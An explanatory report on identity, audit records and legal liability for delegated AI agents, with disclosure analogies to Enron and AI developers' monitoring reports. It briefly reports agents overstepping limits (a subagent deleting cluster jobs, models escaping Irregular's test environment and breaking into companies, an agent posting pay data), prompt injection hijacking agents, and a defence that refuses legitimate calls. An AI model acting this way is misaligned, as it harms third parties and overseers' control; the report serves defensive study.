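None of the three invoice credentials would work at two in the morning, so the nightly job needs a new one for each run. This is a nuisance, but it lets the company apply its current payment rules each time, and a forgotten job stops once nobody renews its permission.

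Revocation can end access sooner. In *xChk* (2026), a proposed identity system, deleting an agent also revokes the credentials of every agent below it. That suits a subagent created for one task, but it would cut too much access for an agent that several departments share. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, which cancels one link and lets the shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. *Overlaying Governance* instead keeps delegations in a live database, where deleting an entry ends the access it supported.

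### Records that show which job an action belonged to

Credentials control what an agent may do next. Mishra and Sharad propose a way to reconstruct what happened, using a gateway, which is software that sits between the agents and their tools. The gateway numbers each delegation and records that number with every tool call, along with the parent delegation's number, the agent and the person the agent acts for. It also translates each tool's terms into a few common verbs, such as "read" and "share", so an investigator can search the records from all the tools at once.

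The gateway issues the numbers itself, because an agent that could write its own could file its actions under another agent's job. When the gateway can't tell which delegation a call belongs to, it records "unknown", because somebody might take a blank to mean that no agent was involved.

For the invoice company, the records might include these.

| Time | Delegation | Parent | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
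| Tue 9:05 | D1 | None | Main agent | Read 400 invoices |
| Tue 9:12 | D2 | D1 | Subagent | Read a purchase order |
| Tue 9:20 | D3 | D2 | Document-reading agent | Read forty delivery notes |
| Tue 9:22 | D3 | D2 | Document-reading agent | Asked for bank details; refused |
| Wed 2:00 | D4 | D1 | Nightly job | Matched three late invoices |

To answer the question about the bank details, an investigator can start from D1 and find D2 and D4 directly below it, and D3 below D2. Together they form a graph of the whole task, including the nightly job, which runs on a different credential and trace. The report on late deliveries would have its own number with no link to D1, so the actions taken for it would stay separate.

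The same records can show when an agent goes beyond its task. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks an agent to summarise the fourth quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Each entry might look ordinary by itself, but the pay table stands out when the entries are grouped under one delegation, and a simple program could flag it without reading any file's contents.

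Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tie the record to the credential more tightly. Their software creates both in the same step and puts the record's number into the credential before signing it, so an investigator can trace a credential directly to the decision that allowed it.

### How well the systems worked in tests

Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the system rejected all 600 attempts. The attacks included using a tool outside the permissions, presenting an expired credential and altering a signed one. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They did not stop an agent from delegating more often than it was allowed to, or from leaving the purpose of a handover blank. This is closer to six tests than 600, because a check that works once on a given kind of forgery should work every time. The rule against blanks is also easy to satisfy, since an agent could enter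 a word as vague as "work".

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system likewise rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session. Their larger tests used prompt injection attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks. Over 949 attempts, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time without the system and never with it. The system cut the success rate on the older GPT-4o from 46% to 5%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't catch.

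When nobody was attacking, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 percentage points fewer of the AgentDojo tasks with the protection in place, partly because the system refuses legitimate calls that its rules don't cover. The researchers wrote those rules from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. A company would know less about what its staff might ask for, so it would probably have to choose between looser rules and more refusals.

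Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, then tried to reconstruct delegations without delegation numbers. In two of three workloads, tracing alone typically found only 4% to 6% of a delegation's actions. A method that also used times, users and tools typically found all of them, but left between about 1,100 and 108,000 possible groupings. The number of possible groupings matters more, because a method can easily find every action by grouping too much together. The paper's text and results table differ on which method produced some of these numbers, so they are best treated as rough.

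The design guarantees that delegation numbers leave only one grouping for calls that pass through the gateway, but just 80% of calls in the simulation did. The more useful result is that typical investigations took one to three search steps instead of six to fourteen. Both researchers work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, so they have an interest in the problem but also know how such investigations go.

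All four systems added little delay.

| System | Time | Other cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash | 2.35 ms added per delegated task, or 0.086% of the total | 340–380 bytes per handover | Ten runs with a live model on one computer |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 0.15 ms for a three-level chain | 3–12 percentage points fewer tasks completed without an attack | 10,000 repetitions for the timing |
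| *Overlaying Governance* | Median check under 7 ms; average up to 2.2 times as long as without agents | 4.5–9.4 ms to record a new delegation | Synthetic data with up to 786,000 relationships |
| Mishra and Sharad | Under 0.3 ms added for 95% of calls | 247 bytes per record | About 70,000 recorded events |

A language model often takes seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice most of these delays. But the measurements come from small or artificial tests, and Mishra and Sharad expect their delay to grow in a large deployment.

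### What a valid credential doesn't show

If the subagent marks an invoice for 10,000 units as matched when the delivery note lists 1,000, its credential is still valid, because it had permission to mark invoices. Otsuka and colleagues point out more broadly that a prompt injection can take over an agent in the middle of a task without affecting its credentials, so every check still passes while the agent works for somebody else.

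The credential may not show which model is running. SPIFFE, an established standard for identifying programs on a network, confirms which machine or software container is making a request. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that SPIFFE doesn't identify the model in use or show how it behaves. A supplier could replace the model without changing the identity that SPIFFE confirms.

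Credentials and gateways also work only where agents have to use them. For instance, they wouldn't have helped with the subagent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster if it could have reached the cluster without them. Mishra and Sharad accept that their gateway can't detect actions that bypass it, and leave it to the company to close the other routes.

### Where the record stops

The document-reading agent's credential stops it from passing on its access to the company's server. But the agent can still send the scans to a subcontractor, and the company's records wouldn't show it.

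The other firm's records might show it, but the company would need a way to match them with its own. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that makes this possible when a task passes through three organisations, each with its own log format. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work. In the meantime, a contract could require the other firm to store the company's delegation number with its own records and produce them on request. That would make the records easier to match, though the company would still have to trust that they were complete.

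### The cost of recording more

Storage is the smallest problem. At the scale Mishra and Sharad simulated, agents would produce 4 million to 1 billion records a day. The extra 247 bytes per record would add 1 to 247 gigabytes a day.

Privacy is harder to protect, because investigators need to link events across agents and over time, and protecting people's privacy often means keeping those events unlinked. Otsuka and colleagues found no framework that does both. A record that ties every action to the finance manager's request also shows much of what she or he did that day. The company could limit who can search by person and delete older records, but an investigation months later might then find nothing.

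Keeping more records only helps if someone reviews them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, yet on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. It would make sense to direct reviewers to refused requests, "unknown" delegations and jobs that suddenly access a new kind of data. Many of these will still be false alarms, because agents often change course for good reasons.

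Strict controls can also backfire. If the company blocks every agent without an approved credential, employees may move useful but unapproved agents to personal accounts, where the company has no records of them. Otsuka and colleagues see no solution without drawbacks, since looser rules would let in agents that the company has good reason to exclude. Quick approval for low-risk agents would probably reduce the problem.

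### Standards and adoption by late 2026

Much of the standards work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Its main document on agent identity began as Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), written by people at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, which sells identity software. It explains how to apply existing standards, including OAuth, the system that lets one app use another on a person's behalf, rather than defining a new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the document and continued it under a new name, but it is still a draft.

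The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) says that several dozen other drafts cover parts of the problem, but that no standard yet defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain of delegation. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number of drafts shows interest more than agreement. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a design for such records in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, and the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses handovers between organisations. In June, the group responsible for OAuth added agents acting for users to its official scope.

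The American government is at an earlier stage. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments by 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session listing from the Identiverse conference. The project would eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples using commercial technology, Biometric Update reported in *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* (2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as potential.

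Singapore's guidance is more specific. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the country's Cyber Security Agency called in October 2025 for short-lived credentials and a register of trusted agents, and ruled out passing privileges between agents without explicit authorisation.

Companies already use some of the technology this requires. Block, the American payments company, runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production to identify its agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has supported OAuth since 2025. But Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent logged in to an MCP server can generally use every tool there. OAuth also handles a single handover well but has no standard way to handle a chain of them. Some credential formats let a holder narrow a credential's permissions without going back to the issuer. But in March no major identity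 provider had built-in support for the two best-known ones, Macaroons and Biscuits, according to *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026).

According to figures Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 24.4% say they can fully see what their agents send one another. As of April, no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised an action at the third or fourth handover.

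## Who is legally responsible when a delegated agent causes harm?

A court can hold someone responsible for an agent's mistake without a perfect record of who delegated what. It can't make the agent pay, so when the invoice company's subagent overpays a supplier or leaks bank details, the court has to decide which person or company bears the loss.

### When people appoint subagents

Lawyers used the terms "agent" and "subagent" long before programmers did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that judges often follow, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person the agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal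 for what the subagent does.

For example, suppose a manufacturer hires a freight broker to ship some machines. With the manufacturer's permission, the broker passes the job to a second broker, who carelessly books an unreliable haulier that loses the machines. The first broker is still responsible to the manufacturer for the loss, which gives it a good reason to choose the second broker carefully.

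The rule covers what the agent owes the principal, which may differ from what the agent owes others. Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a subagent isn't responsible to third parties for the subagent's acts, so an injured third party would have to claim against the subagent or the principal. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for those of independent contractors, whose methods they don't control.

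### Why the rule doesn't fit software

Section 3.15 applies only to persons, which includes companies but not programs. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program can't be a principal or an agent in law because it can't hold rights or owe obligations. The common law treats it as the user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had gone off on a "frolic" of their own, but a user has no such defense for a program, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

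On this view, it makes no legal difference how many subagents the invoice company runs, because all of them are the company's equipment. Another legal party is involved only when the company sends the work to another firm.

If a company's agent orders 1,000 pallets, the law probably treats the order as the company's own. But someone whom the agent harms by accident normally still has to show that the company was careless, and a company that tested its agent well and limited its permissions may not have been careless.

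DeMott was writing two decades before today's agents, about programs that acted within the limits of their programming. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think it's a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. In one of their examples, an assistant has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. Under agency law, the assistant had authority to do this if they reasonably believed the boss had authorised that choice. That test is hard to apply to a program, but a company can set a $100 spending limit.

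The freight broker's reason to choose carefully is harder to reproduce in AI agents. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An operator may lose money when its orchestrator picks a bad subagent, but the loss improves later choices only if the operator can change how the orchestrator chooses.

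### American courts and statutes

The best-known case of a company disowning its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl discuss. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind American courts, but the argument seems unlikely to do much better there.

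Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is closer to delegation. A job applicant says Workday's software, which employers use to screen candidates, discriminated against him. In July 2024 the judge let him pursue the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed his age-discrimination claim to go ahead as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The alleged agent is Workday, a company, so the case is consistent with DeMott's view that software can't be a legal agent.

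None of this settles who is liable when several companies' agents cause harm together. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that AB 316 removes a defence but does not establish which of three companies should pay. Product liability law has rules for makers of component parts, but they rest on the assumption that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose another firm's agent mid-job. A victim would also need a record of each handover to show whose agent caused the harm.

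She suggests three ways that legislators could divide the liability. Suppose three firms are 20%, 30% and 50% at fault for a loss of $36,000, and the third has only $2,000. If each firm owes only its own share, the victim recovers $7,200 + $10,800 + $2,000 = $20,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, the victim can recover all $36,000, and the two solvent firms have to cover the $16,000 that the third can't pay.

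Her third option is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible, unless the developer can show otherwise. Victims would then know which firm to sue. But the developer may have sold a general tool and known nothing about the task, while the company using it chose the task and the permissions. Under the power-and-economics test, that company would usually be mainly responsible.

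### Two laws under which delegation is no excuse

European law already deals with long chains of suppliers in personal data and finance. In both fields, a firm can delegate the work but keeps its legal duty.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the forty delivery notes show drivers' names and signatures, the invoice company is the controller and the document-reading firm is its processor. Any subcontractor that reads the scans is a sub-processor.

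The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their use of outside technology services, and its strictest terms apply to services that support a critical or important function. The invoice company isn't a financial firm, but its bank would have to comply if the bank used the same document reader to process loan applications.

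| | GDPR, Article 28 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who stays responsible | The first processor is fully liable to the controller if a sub-processor fails in its data protection duties | The financial firm remains fully responsible for its own legal duties |
| Contract | States the purpose, duration and types of data; limits the processor to documented instructions; requires it to delete or return the data afterwards | Describes the service, its locations and its security; says whether the provider may subcontract critical work |
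| Records | The processor must supply whatever the controller needs to show compliance | The firm keeps a register of all its technology contracts and gives it to the regulator on request |
| Inspection | The controller or its auditor may inspect the processor | For critical work, the firm, its appointed auditor and the regulator have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit |

Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written permission before it brings in a sub-processor. The permission can be general, but the processor must then announce each new sub-processor in advance so that the controller can object. An agent that finds a new subcontractor and sends it the scans a second later leaves the controller no time to object. In practice, the document-reading firm would have to restrict its agent to subcontractors its customers had already been told about.

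A processor that starts deciding what to do with the data becomes a controller for that use. If the document-reading firm uses the scans to improve its own product without the company's instructions, it takes on a controller's duties. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for a breach from any controller or processor responsible for the damage, and each can be liable for the whole amount. This right covers a driver whose details leak, but not a supplier that is a company.

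DORA requires a financial firm to consider whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would stop the firm or its regulator from monitoring the work. The firm must also consider what would happen if the provider went bankrupt, and the contract must let the firm get its data back. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, says that firms can't delegate their obligations under DORA.

The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) requires that when a provider subcontracts critical work, the subcontractor grant the financial firm and its regulators the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the provider does. Linklaters' *The missing DORA technical standard on subcontracting is found* adds that the contract must make the provider responsible for what its subcontractors supply. An earlier draft of the regulation would have imposed much wider duties to monitor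 the subcontracting chain, but the final version dropped them, according to Jones Day's *Uniform Standards for ICT Subcontracting in EU Financial Sector* (2025). A bank is therefore responsible for what happens in the whole chain but doesn't have to monitor every subcontractor continuously.

This is a useful model for agents because it gives the responsible party a right to inspect. But it depends on a person or company having signed a contract at each link in the chain. An agent that calls a new service under the service's standard terms probably won't get that right.

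### The AI Act and product liability

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, which include ranking job applicants but almost certainly not matching invoices.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage the risks, document the design and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially changes a high-risk system, or repurposes an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk. A company that told its general office agent to rank job applicants could take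 on those duties.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

Dividing responsibility between provider and deployer works best when both know which system is in use. Anita Srinivasan argues that this division leaves gaps when an agent calls another provider's tool during a job, because the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Also, the Act's main penalty is a fine, which doesn't compensate the victim.

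The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to provide compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble says that the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. These powers should help a victim who can't inspect how an agent works.

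But the directive protects only people, and only against certain kinds of damage, such as injury and the loss of private property or data. A family may have a claim if a defective agent deletes its photographs, but the invoice company can't use the directive to recover a $36,000 overpayment caused by an agent and must rely on its contracts and on national law.

### Accept the liability or stop

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility in long chains of agents should follow the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A would claim against B for C's mistakes, and B would then claim against C. They worry that nobody will feel accountable once a chain grows long, and that the person at the start can't reasonably audit an agent several handovers away.

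One proposed answer is the liability firebreak, a point in the delegation chain that the contracts fix in advance. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the other agents' failures, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible actions.

For the invoices, sensible places would be just before the scans leave the company and just before the document-reading firm's agent hires a subcontractor. At the second place, either the firm takes responsibility for the subcontractor or its agent goes back to the company.

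The proposal's main strength is that it makes the parties settle responsibility before any harm occurs, when they can still refuse the job or change the price. It also avoids the problem with fixed limits on delegation depth, because a chain can be as long as the job requires if someone solvent accepts responsibility for it.

But legally the operator, not the agent, has to accept the liability, so the first choice is worth only as much as the operator can pay.

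### If the operator can't pay

Suppose the document-reading firm accepts liability for its subcontractor, whose agent then makes the $36,000 mistake. The firm goes bankrupt owing $360,000 in total, including the invoice company's $36,000. Its only asset is its own $36,000 claim against the subcontractor. The subcontractor, which was at fault, pays that claim in full, but the money goes to all the firm's creditors in proportion to what they are owed. Ignoring legal costs and creditors with priority, the invoice company gets $3,600, a tenth of its loss.

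The company could avoid this by getting a direct promise from the subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a delegate post a bond before starting work. If the customer disputes the result within a set period, a panel of people or AI agents can decide who gets the money. This works best when the bond is large enough to cover the loss. But locking up $36,000 for a 30-day dispute period costs about $148 at 5% annual interest, and the firm charges only $20 for the job.

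Insurance, which Tomašev and colleagues mention as protection for human users, would be cheaper because it spreads the risk. If one job in 10,000 caused such a loss, the premium would average $3.60 a job plus the insurer's costs and profit. Spreading the risk will be harder if many agents run on the same model, because one flawed update could produce thousands of claims in a night.

An operator could also abuse the firebreak by running its agent through a shell company that has $1,000 in the bank and accepts unlimited liability at every firebreak. Enron's Chewco had a similar weakness, since hardly any of its capital came from an owner who could absorb a loss. A promise to accept liability should therefore count only up to the amount the operator can pay or has insured, and the agent should have to stop above that amount.

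Contractual liability does little for parties outside the contracts. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into had no contract with Irregular, whose test environment the models had left. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the party that caused the harm also held the main record of it. The firm advises companies to require their suppliers to report incidents that start in a supplier's systems and reach the company's own, but a company with no contractual link to the party that caused the harm would still depend on general law.

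### Responsibility without control

The second choice at a firebreak, stopping to ask a person, has a different weakness, which is that the person may approve a request they can't assess. At 9:20 the finance manager might be asked whether the document-reading agent may use a subcontractor she has never heard of. She can't assess the subcontractor, but forty scans are waiting and the last thirty requests were all fine, so she clicks yes. If the subcontractor leaks the scans, the record will show that a human approved its use.

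Tomašev and colleagues call this a moral crumple zone, using the researcher Madeleine Elish's term. A person with no real control absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues want software to make people stop and think before risky approvals, but accept that people who get too many requests start approving them automatically. Their own firebreaks could easily have this effect if the contracts put too many in the chain.

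Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that who gave the system its authority matters more than whether a human is nominally in the process. If an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, legal duties should follow from that decision. The finance manager's employer would then be responsible, rather than the manager who clicked, and the employer can change how many requests she receives and what information they contain.

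TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes a related argument from the security writer Bruce Schneier. A company is liable for the mistakes of the writers and lawyers it hires. If it could escape that liability by using AI instead, it would have a reason to replace them even where the AI did worse work.

These replies are convincing for a large company, which can test an agent, restrict its permissions and negotiate with suppliers, but they are weaker for a small one. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that an AI agent may have "shadow principals" besides the user it is supposed to serve, and that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with them. The developer is an obvious candidate, since it can change a model's behaviour overnight for every customer.

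A florist who pays $20 a month for an agent controls some things, such as whether it can reach her bank account, and it's fair to hold her responsible for those. But she can't inspect the model or negotiate the terms of her contract. Those terms may well limit the developer's liability to the fees she has paid. If a bad update makes the agent delete her customer records, the new directive won't help her, because it doesn't cover data used for work.

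## What should be disclosed about activity left outside the boundary, and who should check it?

A supplier that doesn't know an outside agent is reading its delivery notes can't object, ask for a guarantee or insure itself. Enron's investors had much the same problem. The reforms that followed changed which entities a company must consolidate, but they also required companies to describe what they still left out and made named people responsible for the description.

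### Reporting the entities left out

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. On its instructions, the SEC began requiring companies to explain their off-balance-sheet arrangements under a separate heading in management's discussion, the part of the annual report where executives explain the results in words. (In 2020 the SEC dropped the separate heading, so companies now cover the subject wherever it fits.)

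Accounting rules require a company to report the most it could lose from a variable interest entity (VIE) that it doesn't consolidate, explain how it calculated that figure, and show it beside the VIE-related amounts already on its balance sheet. The company must also describe the VIE's purpose, size and financing.

In the earlier example of an entity with assets of 100, suppose the sponsor guarantees the 86 of bank loans but has found a way not to consolidate the entity. The sponsor's expected cost is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 under management's first description of the risk and 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 under the second. Its maximum exposure is 86 under both, so it can't lower that figure by choosing convenient probabilities.

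The maximum can still mislead. The sponsor would lose all 86 only if the assets became worthless, so readers may dismiss the figure as unrealistic. The figure can also be too low, because it normally covers only contractual obligations and omits voluntary rescues, such as Citigroup's rescue of its SIVs.

### Signatures, controls and inspectors

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have reviewed the report, know of no material false statement or omission in it, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the offence was wilful.

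They also certify that the company has procedures for bringing important information to them. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse than it was at Enron, where the daily report on the Raptors' shortfall apparently never reached the board.

Management must report each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and at larger listed companies the auditor gives a separate opinion. A company can fail this test without any known error in its figures, because the test assesses whether its procedures would catch one.

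The accounting profession had largely policed itself until then. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years.

### What the SEC's staff found in 2005

Congress also asked how much was still off the books. For *Report and Recommendations Pursuant to Section 401(c)* (2005), SEC staff examined filings from the 100 largest listed companies and 100 others chosen at random, then scaled up the results to the whole market.

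They estimated that companies had committed to $1.25 trillion in future lease payments that appeared only in the notes to their accounts. This total was not discounted, so the present value of the debt would have been smaller. Another $535 billion in retirement obligations was missing from balance sheets, partly because the trusts that run pension plans were exempt from consolidation even though they resemble SPEs.

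Leases clustered just below the thresholds that would have put them on the balance sheet. One threshold was 90% of the asset's value, so a company could sign a lease worth 89% and report no debt. The staff recommended new rules for leases and pensions, and criticised companies that thought technical compliance was enough even when readers couldn't understand the result. The staff could count only what companies had reported, so the study can't show how much was missing from both the balance sheet and the notes.

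FASB brought pension shortfalls onto balance sheets in 2006, but most leases stayed off until 2019. Disclosure gave regulators the evidence for a better lease rule, but it also allowed companies to keep using the old one for 14 years.

### Did investors use the disclosures?

Professional investors and analysts used the lease notes. Rating agencies and analysts commonly multiplied a year's rent by about eight and added the result to a company's debt, so they might treat annual rent of $10 million as $80 million of borrowing.

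The evidence from banks is less encouraging. Well before the run of August 2007, FASB's rules required sponsors to report their maximum exposure, yet conduits had no detectable effect on banks' share prices in the months before the run. Investors may have ignored the figures, or read them and thought a loss unlikely. Oz found that trading in banks' shares became cheaper after the 2010 consolidation, which suggests that investors had not got everything they needed from the notes. But FASB had also expanded the notes by then, so the effect of consolidation is hard to separate from the effect of the fuller notes.

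Investors seem to use a disclosure more when they can turn it into a number they already care about. For example, they can easily convert a rent bill into an equivalent amount of debt, but a huge maximum loss is easy to ignore when the disclosure doesn't indicate how likely it is.

### What AI developers publish about monitoring

AI developers have no common format for reporting how much of their agents' activity they monitor. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its coverage for August 2026 ranged from a small fraction of 1% to every response, depending on the type of use. OpenAI has described its coverage less precisely, as most of its internal coding work and many of its training runs.

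A range is more informative than an average, because an average of 90% could hide an area with no monitoring at all.

Developers have given outsiders some access to check these practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that agents inside the companies would operate outside human control. METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

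Developers' general promises are harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared AI companies' safety policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at AI companies would score 54%. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

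Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and now promises a risk report every three to six months that notes each redaction and any important changes in its safeguards. It also plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work centrally and use AI to look for problems. That would improve coverage a lot, but only if Anthropic knows where all the work is happening.

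### The platforms missing from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety assessment published in February, left out a large group of users. It gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that Anthropic's models would help individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards it listed for the more capable models included real-time filters on conversations and manual vetting of users exempt from those filters.

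At the time, the wrongly applied setting was keeping those filters off Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where paid workers rate its models' answers. The workers had generated roughly 133 million exchanges by the time Anthropic closed the gap in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

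Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about, and Anthropic conceded that such an attacker could probably have been hired. The setting was meant only for internal use. It had also stopped the filters from keeping records, so finding a dangerous conversation later meant searching the raw transcripts.

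Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of those 378 chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were about work that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

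Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That seems reasonable given what the staff found, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. More worryingly, Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. It had already found a problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, one of those models was Mythos Preview, running without biological filters that block answers.

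In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the February assessment hadn't considered the human-feedback platforms. It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

### How this differs from a restatement

Anthropic, like Enron in November 2001, was correcting an error about what belonged inside the boundary. Enron had left out JEDI and its debts, and Anthropic the human-feedback platforms. Measuring everything else more accurately wouldn't have fixed either omission.

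A listed American company that decides investors can no longer rely on its old accounts must announce this within four business days. Anthropic published its correction on 14 August, about four months after the gap closed. Its policy allows this delay, because Anthropic generally reports changes in its safeguards in the next scheduled risk report. rud.is calls the correction a quiet retroactive downgrade. A short notice in April or May, once the filters were back on, would have warned people relying on the February rating much sooner.

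The correction is also less informative than Enron's. Enron's investors could see that the company had understated its 1997 debt by $711 million, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much extra risk separates "very low" from "low". Anthropic also writes the definitions behind its risk thresholds, whereas companies can lobby FASB but can't rewrite its rules themselves. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. thezvi expects leading AI companies to change a threshold, or get around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless.

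Anthropic disclosed the error voluntarily, and according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Heavy penalties for honest corrections could discourage companies from looking for errors. Penalties would make more sense for companies that hide a known gap or fail to run the checks that would have found one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need more than access to a finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and much depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. An outsider can't check those procedures by sending the model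 test questions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff with the widest access; others with less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | An agreed scope for each team, and no internal Slack messages |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors publish independently |
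| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

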